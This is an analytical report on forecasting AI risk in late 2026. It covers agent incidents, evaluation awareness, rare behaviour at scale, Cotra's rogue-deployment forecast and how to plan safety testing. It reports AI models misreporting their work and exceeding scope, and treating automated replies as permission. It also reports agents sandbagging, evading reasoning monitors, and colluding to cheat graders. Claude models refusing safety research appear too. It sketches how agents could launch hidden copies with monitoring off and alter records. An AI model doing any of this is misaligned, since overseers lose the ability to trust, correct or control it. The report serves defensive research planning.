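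The instructions also affected the result. According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, AISI found malicious actions in up to 12% of runs in an earlier test when the instructions left unclear whether internet access was in scope. For the September study, AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

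Astra asked for permission before many of its attacks, which looks like an improvement, since Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. But the reply was an automatic message telling the model to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. A company that lets software answer its agents' questions could have the same problem.

### Two successors to GPT-6 Astra

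OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but shelved it because of its behaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users about its work.

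OpenAI has not published the rates, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the model was. The case still shows that a developer can, within weeks, build a successor that behaves worse than its current model. It also counts in favour of OpenAI's tests, which found the problem before any customer used the model.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and it shows roughly what "slightly more capable" means in practice. It scores 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On a test of scientific work, it scores nine points higher.

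Its behaviour changed less evenly. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought in some tests. OpenAI also found that it was easier to jailbreak, and adjusted its refusals to compensate.

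Zvi argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The scores alone don't show that, but testers can now see less, so equal scores are less reassuring than they would have been a year earlier. For researchers, the most immediate problem may be agents that leave obstacles out of their reports. An agent that reports a successful experiment without mentioning that half the data failed to load could spoil a safety study without attacking anything.

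### When models recognise a test

OpenAI saw evaluation awareness grow during training in 2025. Over one run, the rate at which a model reasoned about how it was being tested or overseen rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Astra seems to notice tests much more often. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its Astra samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Apollo warned that a low rate of misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour, Transformer reports.

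OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes a model that reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it from one that acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Only the second directly spoils a result. But OpenAI's measure counts awareness only when the model puts it into words, so a model could act on unstated awareness and spoil a result without being counted.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and always behaves well when it does. If testers see a misbehaviour rate of r, the rate when the model does not recognise a test is

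u = r / (1 − a).

With an observed rate of 1%:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour rate when it does not |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 41.1% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 100% |

At the level of test recognition Apollo measured, the correction is less than a factor of two. As recognition approaches 100%, the observed rate becomes almost useless for estimating behaviour outside tests. A small increase in recognition therefore weakens the evidence much more when recognition is already high, and GPT-6.2 Astra has moved towards that higher level.

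Simulated tests could also overstate how often a model would attack, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may consider an attack harmless and carry it out more readily than in reality. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its supply-chain results. AISI thinks Astra could attempt such an attack outside a simulation, but 29.2% is not an estimate of how often it would.

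Evaluation awareness could distort capability measurements too. OpenAI's biology tests showed very little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Zvi suspects that the new model recognised some tests and deliberately underperformed. Nobody has shown this, and the tests may have covered different skills. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to, so disappointing scores from its successors are worth rechecking.

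Hiding a test from a capable agent is hard. In April, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and took steps to conceal the agent's location. AISI reports that the agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Testers may see realistic behaviour more reliably if they give the agent real work, with monitoring and tight limits on what it can damage, than if they try to disguise the test better.

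### Why rare behaviour appears at scale

A behaviour too rare to appear in a small test can appear once thousands of copies of a model are running, as with the message board that OpenAI's agents set up. If a behaviour occurs in one in 10,000 runs on average, the chance that it occurs at least once in 10,000 independent runs is about 63%. A developer can therefore see a new behaviour after release even though the model hasn't changed since testing.

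A test that finds no failures puts only a rough limit on the failure rate. If a behaviour never appears in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. For a test the size of AISI's, with 475 runs, the true rate could still be as high as one in 160. Over a million similar runs, that would be more than 6,000 cases.

Copies of the same model behave in correlated ways, especially when they have the same instructions. Suppose one situation in 100 leads one copy in 100 to misbehave, and the other 99 situations are safe. The average rate is one in 10,000, so a developer that runs 10,000 copies should expect one case on average, however it distributes them. If it spreads the runs over many situations, it has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one case. If it puts all 10,000 copies into a single situation chosen at random, there is a 99% chance that nothing happens and a 1%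 chance that about 100 copies misbehave at once.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra makes the same point about people. If 1,200 copies of someone were in identical rooms facing the same threat, seeing what one did would tell us a great deal about the rest. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggests that this correlation between copies helps explain why none of the July agents alerted a human. So a tester learns more from running 100 copies in each of 100 situations than from running 10,000 copies in one.

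In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate rare risks without running a full deployment. For each query in a test set, they estimate the chance that the model's answer shows an unwanted behaviour, even if that chance is far too small for the behaviour to turn up in a few tries. The highest chance in the set grows predictably as the set gets larger, so they can extrapolate from the riskiest queries to larger sets than they tested. For example, if the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, the riskiest of 10,000 might have a chance of about one in 10,000. The forecasts held up for sets as much as 1,000 times larger than the test set.

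The method relies on users sending the same kinds of queries that the testers did. It would have been little help in July unless OpenAI's test set had included agents with impossible tasks and a shared package store. It also needs many samples, which are slow to collect when a single agent run can take hours. And if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the extrapolation will be based on the wrong numbers.

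Developers now also try to test models under conditions closer to real use. OpenAI reports that it replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation, and that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. A behaviour that occurs in one in 18,000 tasks would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a set that large, though the monitor would still have to catch it. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that flags for less serious misbehaviour were almost as common in Astra as in Sol, and takes this as a sign that OpenAI had suppressed the worst symptoms without fixing the cause. That is possible, but training that teaches a model to avoid serious harm first would produce the same pattern.

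AISI's September study instead used real incidents to design situations in which rare behaviour is likely. This method finds known failures efficiently, and AISI believes it could do much more of this testing. But Help Net Security also quotes AISI as saying that finding failures no earlier model has shown remains an unsolved technical problem.

### Cotra's forecast of a rogue deployment

After investigating the July attack, Cotra published a forecast at the end of August 2026. It concerns a rogue deployment, meaning copies of a model running inside an AI company without its permission or oversight. The argument has four steps:

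1. AI capabilities will continue to advance extremely quickly.
2. Unwanted behaviour may make another jump as large as the one between the reward hacks of early 2026 and the July attack. She lists the size of the group, cooperation between agents, the ambition and time span of their goals, and deceptiveness.
3. Agents with such motives would try very hard to keep a hidden, lasting deployment inside the company.
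4. Frontier agents will probably be capable of establishing one within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

The six months apply only to the fourth step. Cotra also wrote that, compared with earlier reward hacks, the July attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, and some readers took this to mean a takeover within six months. A few days later she explained that the takeover would come at the end of a longer sequence, in which the hidden agents bring newer models into the group and weaken the company's monitoring while people hand over more of the company's work to AI. By then, governments and armed forces would depend on the same systems. She considers this plausible but gives no date for it.

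Agents could have a reason to start a rogue deployment even without a grand plan. In the interview, Cotra says the July agents worked within fixed budgets and constantly thought about how much they had left. They could not start new agents. If one had found an easy way to do so, she thinks it would have posted the method on the message board and others would have used it. Agents with an employee's permissions could start new copies with monitoring switched off and tell them to find ways to cheat on the original test. The copies would have no tasks of their own to submit, so they could work on cheating full time.

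This answers part of Gary Marcus's objection that the July agents only wanted to pass a test and had formed no high-level goal. A rogue deployment could also start because agents wanted to pass a test. It's less clear why it would continue after the test ended. Cotra suggests that agents might pass on the goal of keeping the group going, and that groups that did this would last longer than others. No incident so far has shown this happening.

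### Whether agents will be capable enough

The strongest new evidence for rapid progress came on 1 December 2026. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern defences and no planted route of attack. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

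*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Given only their objective, the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. So AISI, an expert institute that had followed these models closely, still underestimated what they would do within the year.

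The Zero Energy range differs from real networks. Its computers had automatic protection, but no security staff watched for intruders. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but cautioned that it does not show a model could evade a capable security team.

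A covert deployment depends on evading detection. Irregular found Astra no better than Sol at evasion, and Zvi reports that its cyber tests showed no improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. If models remain worse at evasion than at attack, developers should be able to catch even models that can break into almost any system.

But agents inside an AI company start with advantages that Zero Energy's attackers lacked. Their normal work includes running code on the company's computers, so an extra job may not stand out. According to Zvi, OpenAI's list of threats includes research agents that obtain credentials or copies of model weights. Agents have also shown some ability to persist. At Hugging Face in July, they ran a group of self-restarting processes across 11 machines, so deleting individual processes would not have stopped the attack.

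Cotra says in the interview that agents in late 2026 might already be able to set up a rogue deployment, and that she doesn't have enough information to rule it out. Outsiders can't check her estimate well because it depends on each company's internal security.

### Whether another jump in behaviour is likely

One incident is weak evidence of a trend. Cotra compares the reward hacks people knew about in early 2026 with the most extreme case found by August. The number of agents grew over that period, so the worst case would probably have become more extreme even if each agent's propensities had stayed the same. Testers were also looking harder for problems after the first reports. AISI's July study, which measured five models the same way, found no general rise.

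Some of the four kinds of change in her argument also have more evidence than others. Group size seems the most likely to grow, because companies are already running large teams of agents on purpose.

Cooperation could grow quickly if developers train groups of agents together and reward them for the group's result. Patel compares such a group to an ant colony, whose members cooperate far more than people do because they don't reproduce separately. Cotra replies that developers can choose whether agents cooperate, since they have also trained game-playing AI systems to compete. The July agents did not always cooperate. One persuaded others to run risky experiments on the grader but backed out when its own turn came, because it put the risk of ruining its run above 10% and thought it would learn little.

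The agents' ambition is harder to measure. They sought internet access, credentials and shared tools, which would help with many different projects. This resembles what researchers have long predicted, that AI systems with very different goals will seek similar resources. But the agents sought them to pass a test within a few days, so we can't tell from this incident whether they would pursue a goal for months.

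Becoming deceptive may require the smallest change. The July agents barely thought about people. On 19 July, a later group of OpenAI agents gained administrator control of the computers they were running on, then acted so conspicuously that OpenAI's security team quickly shut them down. Cotra doubts that this carelessness is fixed, because the same models can give subtle advice about human relationships when used as chatbots.

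She thinks the agents tried to deceive an automatic grader because they had read about one in the ExploitGym paper. If they had read that people check transcripts for cheating, as METR's staff do, she expects they would have made equally ambitious attempts to deceive people. They might have read the company's Slack messages to see whether anyone had noticed them, limited their activity to avoid attention, and altered the records that human investigators use. She argues that none of this is obviously harder than what they did.

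For a safety researcher, the most useful part of the forecast is the prediction that agents will behave differently after a small change in the information they have. The prediction does not depend on a stronger model, so someone could test it with current models.

In the interview, Patel raised the possibility that hacking tests prime models to hack and that ordinary research would not. Cotra answered that OpenAI had described an agent that also broke out of its environment and cheated when given a biology task that was impossible because a tool was missing. She thinks the impossible task was the more important factor, but nobody has rerun the July conditions with different tasks, because OpenAI has shut down the main model involved.

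*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed cases. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, often refused to help with safety research because of concerns about its direction or about training themselves. The models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about whether Astra or Mythos 5 would sabotage research. The refusals suggest that a more cautious model can also hinder safety research.

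### Whether security and training can prevent it

In the interview, Cotra says that a rogue deployment is quite likely to be possible within six months unless companies improve their security dramatically. OpenAI has made large changes since July, so the outcome depends partly on whether those changes are enough.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stronger isolation, more monitoring and stricter alignment requirements. OpenAI encrypts saved versions of Astra and monitors every internal use of Astra models with tools, and the monitoring system can alert staff who can stop a job. OpenAI says new models must pass alignment tests before wider internal use. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut off internet access for its most capable models when it resumed training in October.

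Each of these measures would have made the July attack harder. Cutting internet access stops a model from reaching companies such as Hugging Face, but does less against a deployment that stays on the developer's own machines. Monitoring is the main defence there, so the monitoring flaw that outside reviewers found in October is more worrying, even though OpenAI says it has fixed the flaw.

Monitoring also depends partly on readable reasoning, which has become less reliable. When OpenAI told Sol to hide its intentions, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly every case. With Astra, it caught fewer than 11%, according to Forkast. The models were following instructions, so these tests measure capability. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. Zvi notes that monitors that see a model's actions as well as its reasoning can still catch particular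 attempts at sabotage or escape.

Better training could reduce the number of agents that try. Astra's results on OpenAI's tests suggest this could work, but its results in AISI's simulation and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are reasons not to rely on it. A large reduction would help a great deal even if some agents still tried, because the July message board needed one agent to start it and hundreds of others willing to join. With fewer willing agents, a founder would have few others to recruit, and more agents might be willing to alert a person.

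A rogue deployment is less likely than agents being capable of one. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70% chance agents will be capable by the spring, a 20% chance that a capable group tries, and a 30% chance that the attempt gets past the company's security and lasts. The combined chance is about 4%. Readers will lower the 20% if they doubt that July was part of a trend, or raise it if they expect thousands of similar agents to face impossible tasks. The three numbers also depend on one another, since agents that are better at hiding are both more capable of a rogue deployment and more likely to make it last.

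It may be hard to tell afterwards whether the forecast was right, because a successful covert deployment would leave no public report. Cotra warns that future groups could hide their activity better and that companies could play down what they find, so the July attack may be the clearest warning anyone gets.

### What to expect by mid-2027

In the table below, "already observed" means someone has seen the behaviour at least once under the stated conditions, not that it is common in ordinary use.

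| Expectation | Status | Basis or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Models attempt forbidden shortcuts in hard hacking tests | Already observed | All five models in AISI's July study did |
| A new version stays within scope less reliably than the one before | Already observed | GPT-6.1 Astra, in OpenAI's internal tests |
| Agents invent identities to deceive people during an attack | Already observed | Mythos 5 on the live internet, Astra in simulation |
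| Isolated agents find one another and cooperate on cheating | Already observed | About 1,200 OpenAI agents in July |
| Models evade monitors of their reasoning when told to | Already observed | Astra, in adversarial tests |
| Models take over a small hardened network with no defenders | Already observed | Both Astra models on Zero Energy |
| Clean alignment tests become weaker evidence as models recognise more of them | Already observed, and likely to increase | GPT-6.2 Astra showed more awareness than GPT-6 Astra |
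| A group of agents deliberately hides its activity from company staff | Plausible within six months | More likely if agents learn that people review their work |
| Models evade monitoring of their reasoning on a large scale without instructions to do so | Plausible within six months | Astra has the ability in some tests, but its propensity is uncertain |
| Agents start unauthorised copies inside an AI company, and staff find them within days | Plausible within six months | Requires permission to launch agents and a gap in monitoring |
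| Agents keep copies running on poorly secured computers elsewhere | Plausible within six months | They would need to steal model weights or use an open-weight model |
| A hidden deployment lasts for months and recruits newer models | Speculative | Requires lasting goals and better evasion than tests have shown |
| Hidden agents corrupt the training of later models to make them loyal to the group | Speculative | OpenAI lists corrupted research as a threat, but nobody has reported a case |
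| A rogue deployment leads to a takeover of the company or of governments | Speculative | Cotra considers it plausible but sets no date |

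## Planning research and evaluations for the next models

A researcher can turn a six-month forecast into a plan by working out which of her conclusions it would overturn. Most safety results depend on something models can't do, or didn't do under particular test conditions, and researchers don't always write these assumptions down. The plan has four steps:

1. List the safety results she relies on, and write next to each what it assumes about models' abilities, habits and surroundings.
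2. Project each ability six months ahead as a range, and mark every assumption that the top of the range would break.
3. Retest the marked assumptions, starting with those that have the least time left and would do the most harm if wrong.
4. Record dated predictions with probabilities, and what she will do if each comes true.

For someone planning in December 2026, part of the list might look like this:

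| Safety result | What it assumes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor that reads the chain of thought catches sabotage | Models write out the reasoning that matters | Retest now with a monitor that also sees actions, since Astra evaded reasoning-only monitors when told to |
| An alignment test finds no misbehaviour | The model rarely recognises the test | Measure recognition in the same runs |
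| An agent stays inside its sandbox | Copies of the agent can't reach one another | Repeat with many agents that share a service |
| AI gives novices little help with laboratory work | Models are no better than those of mid-2025 | Overdue for a repeat |
| Security staff would notice a model breaking in | Models stay poor at evasion | Recheck at every release |

Evasion barely improved in 2026, so nothing suggests that the last assumption is about to fail. It is still worth checking regularly, because several other safety arguments depend on it.

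A useful prediction includes a date, a source that will settle it and a consequence. For example, a forecaster might write "40% that METR publishes an 80% time horizon above 12 hours by 15 June 2027, in which case we stop unsupervised overnight runs". She can later score each prediction as (p − o)², where p is her probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Her 40% would score 0.36 if the event happened and 0.16 if it didn't. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25, so her average over a few dozen predictions should be lower than that.

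### How long a safety margin lasts

A safety margin is the time left before a model breaks an assumption, minus the time a researcher needs to find out. If the assumption concerns a time horizon, the margin is

M = D × log₂(T / h) − a − L − r,

where D is the doubling time, T is the horizon at which the argument fails and h is the last measured horizon. The other terms are the age of that measurement (a), the lead of internal models over public ones (L) and the time needed to run a new test (r).

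Suppose a company argues that its agents can't secretly disable its monitoring, because the job would take a skilled person 12 hours and no model can reliably finish a job that long. The argument holds only while the 80% horizon is below 12 hours. The last measured horizon is 3.1 hours, so the threshold is 1.95 doublings away. Suppose also that the measured model came out two months ago, internal models are two months ahead of public ones, and a new test takes six weeks.

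| Time left | 4-month doubling time | 89-day doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| From 3.1 to 12 hours | 7.8 months | 5.7 months |
| After subtracting the age of the measurement | 5.8 months | 3.7 months |
| After subtracting the lead of internal models | 3.8 months | 1.7 months |
| After subtracting the time to test | 2.3 months | About a week |

The company appeared to have more than half a year, but it has to start testing within ten weeks, or within days if progress is fast. By the same calculation, with the same delays, it should start the next round of testing once the latest published horizon reaches 4.6 hours if progress is slower, or 3.3 hours if it is faster.

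Errors in the starting value matter even more. METR's alternative curves changed one model's 80% horizon by a factor of two, or one full doubling. If the true value here were 6.2 hours, the company would lose four months at the slower rate and almost three at the faster one, making both margins negative. In that case, it should treat the assumption as already broken while it runs the test.

The threshold needs as much scrutiny as the trend. An 80% success rate is too lenient a limit if an agent can retry unnoticed. But benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, so the true margin could also be longer.

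### Retesting intervals in developers' policies

Developers' safety policies also have to set how long a test result stays valid. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set a three-month interval between evaluations. It also included a "scaling buffer", which was meant to leave room for a model to grow sixfold in scale after a test without becoming dangerous.

After a year of the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer (Anthropic, 2026). Its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence anyway. In October 2024, it extended the interval between tests to six months so that staff would not have to rush to get a model's best performance. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but added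 that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

A policy can also set the interval by effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as added computing power. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, requires developers to test any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one they tested. It also requires retesting at least every six months, because improvements after training can add abilities without a large new run. Before scaling up, a developer must argue in writing that the next round of training won't cross a danger threshold the developer isn't ready for, and an outside party must approve the argument.

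A fixed interval fails when progress speeds up because more progress then happens in the same number of months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, but grows 81-fold a year if the rate of progress doubles.

| Time between tests | Growth at the normal rate | Growth at double the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 3 times |
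| 6 months | 3 times | 9 times |

With these numbers, testing every six months stays comfortably within a sixfold buffer at the normal rate but exceeds it at double that rate. METR's main estimate for Anthropic in November was 1.9 times the old rate. Testing after each fourfold increase in effective compute adjusts automatically, with tests every 7.6 months at the normal rate and every 3.8 months at double. But the developer has to estimate effective compute, and a new harness or a bigger run-time budget can make a model more capable without changing that estimate.

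Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, has a more flexible schedule. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also produces a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, not when it finishes training the model, so a slow determination delays the analysis.

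A risk report can also be 30 days out of date when it appears. The August 2026 report covered events up to 15 July, and Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. If the next report comes six months later, readers could be relying on information seven months old, unless a separate analysis has covered the months in between. If horizons double every four months, they more than triple in seven.

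OpenAI has moved towards more frequent testing. When it updated its Preparedness Framework, it said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run, so it had built automated tests to keep up. It runs slower, expert-led "deep dives" alongside them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI treats any single attempt to measure a model's best performance as a lower bound, which is sensible because a better harness may appear a month later. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Many earlier policies concentrated on the finished model.

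Testers can also assess a company over a period of time, rather than assessing each model separately. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. This kind of assessment covers unreleased models and the permissions staff give them, which testing only at each release can miss. But it goes out of date just as quickly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than four months after the period ended.

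### METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

A recent assessment can still rest on weak evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating dangerous research because it couldn't replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

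METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that this evidence was inadequate. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, which covers both 1% and 49%. Even if all 16 had chosen it, the survey would still have been compatible with a substantial risk.

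The survey's design may also have pushed answers towards lower risk. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the key table asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic asked the five people whose initial answers implied a higher risk to clarify what they meant, but did not follow up with people whose answers were reassuring. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

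METR's objection to the argument itself, that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration, matters more for forecasting. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could become much faster. By November, Anthropic had told investors that it had met its threshold for such an acceleration, with people still directing its research.

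METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but it also relied on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field. That evidence came too late to inform the decision to release the model, and a forecaster won't have it for a model that nobody has deployed. By the time METR finished its review in late April, Claude Mythos Preview existed, and neither the report nor the review applied to it.

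METR recommends changes that would improve almost any staff survey about the next model, such as letting people give any percentage, or at least adding an option below 1%. It also suggests surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, and reporting how long each person had used the model. For earlier warning, it recommends tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research, which can change before a finished model shows the effect.

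### When inability stops being an argument

Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 was an inability argument, that a model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. These arguments are attractive because failing one easy test can rule out harder tasks. If a model can't answer basic questions about a pathogen, it can't guide a novice through making one. But a model that passes the easy test may be dangerous or may still be far from it.

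In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes why researchers were worried. The biology benchmark Lab-Bench came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the benchmark's questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts scored with internet access.

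Shlegeris was right about the direction but somewhat early for the most serious cases. In February 2026, about a year later, Anthropic wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. METR could still agree then that Opus 4.6 was incapable of such research. For hacking, the argument held at OpenAI until September 2026, when OpenAI said Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In November, OpenAI gave a specialised version, GPT-6 Cyber, only to vetted customers. The model had helped write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

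Harder tests can extend an inability argument for a while. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests anyone could run within about a year. One example tests whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Researchers can then design easier-to-run tests of the skills a model would need for the full task. A model that passes the limit eval may still lack the dangerous ability, but there is no practical way left to check. Karnofsky says developers should then assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the ability and act accordingly.

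Once developers can no longer argue that a model is incapable of causing harm, their safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) has to rest on control or alignment. In a control evaluation, testers assume the model is trying to cause harm. People, often with help from AI, devise attacks for it to attempt, and the testers count how many get past the monitors and restrictions. Redwood Research compares this to a bank, which installs safeguards because some tellers will probably be dishonest. Developers who rely on alignment argue that the model won't try to cause harm, but their argument depends on tests that the model may recognise as tests.

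Control also depends on a model's inability, but only its inability to beat the monitors, so researchers still have to retest as models improve. Anthropic accepts that early safety cases about misaligned models may rely heavily on limits to the models' capabilities, and expects to add restrictions, monitoring and evidence about the models' propensities as risk becomes harder to rule out. For the most capable models, the company also recommends considering whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety.

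Researchers planning for mid-2027 should expect a model's inability to cause harm to be least useful as a safety argument for hacking, and more useful for long, undetected sabotage, where models have improved less. They can do the control work before they need it by building a monitoring system and attacking it while models are still poor at evasion, when mistakes in the system do much less harm.

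### Testing with less time and access

The plan also has to allow for how little access outside testers get. In July 2026, some testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that companies now give them days instead of weeks with a model before release. Testers often share a single connection and quickly reach its usage limit.

Better tests also take longer to run. GPT-6 Astra's median attempt on AISI's hardened network took 42.6 hours, so a tester with five days could finish two attempts of that length in sequence, and a dozen would take three weeks. Tests that use unpublished software flaws are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that his company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws alone for a test that uses 50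 of them would cost $2.5 million to $5 million.

Testers can prepare by building and debugging a test on an older model, agreeing on the scoring rules in advance, and deciding which three or four assumptions to check in case they get only a few days of access. They can also ask for earlier access. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should happen during training, because a misaligned model can already cause harm at that stage or in internal tests. Companies decide whether to allow this, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with them.

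Testers also need to know how the company uses the model. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said companies' published tests may not represent how they run models internally, where some safeguards can be off (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). Testers who get only the customer version should limit their conclusions to that version, because harnesses and system prompts can change behaviour a great deal.

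### Deciding in advance what a warning means

OpenAI had warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. About six weeks earlier, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using the board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In its own report, OpenAI accepted that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

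OpenAI's staff had no rule that this kind of behaviour should stop a run. Slow detection was not the main problem, since the June alert came two weeks before the attack. Still, it's easier to see which alert mattered in hindsight, and a large company's security tools produce many false alarms.

A rough calculation shows why how staff respond to an alert matters as much as the monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of break-in attempts, and the attempts are independent. If staff shut the agents down at the first alert, the agents succeed only if their first attempt gets past the monitor, which has a 5% chance of happening. If staff let the agents continue and they make 20 attempts, the chance that at least one gets past the monitor is 64%.

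OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system finding concerning activity. If the activity is likely to have breached a critical security boundary, staff are then expected to pause it unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Smaller research teams can similarly list, before a run starts, the observations that would end it and the person with authority to stop it.

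### Choosing what to work on

Work on current models gives quick, reliable feedback, but the next release may make the work obsolete. Work on later problems could last longer, but researchers may misjudge what those problems will look like. As a compromise, researchers can study a future problem in a current model by changing the model's situation. For example, they could test Cotra's prediction about deception by giving agents documents that say people will review their work. To test whether a method is likely to last, researchers can run it on two or three past generations of models. If it got worse from one generation to the next, they shouldn't expect it to keep working on the next one.

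Working on problems in today's models makes most sense when the margin will run out before the project ends, or when the next models will probably share the weakness, as with tasks that reward cheating. A problem that has no example in today's models, such as a hidden group that recruits its successors, deserves some effort because nobody will have time to start from nothing if it appears. But a team that spends all its time on such problems has few ways to find out that it is wrong.

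A team must also choose between testing one feared behaviour thoroughly and testing many behaviours lightly. With 1,000 independent runs and no failures, it can put a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the rate of one behaviour. If it divides the same runs evenly among ten behaviours and still sees no failures, the limit for each is about 3%. Narrow tests are therefore better for checking whether a known problem is rare enough to tolerate.

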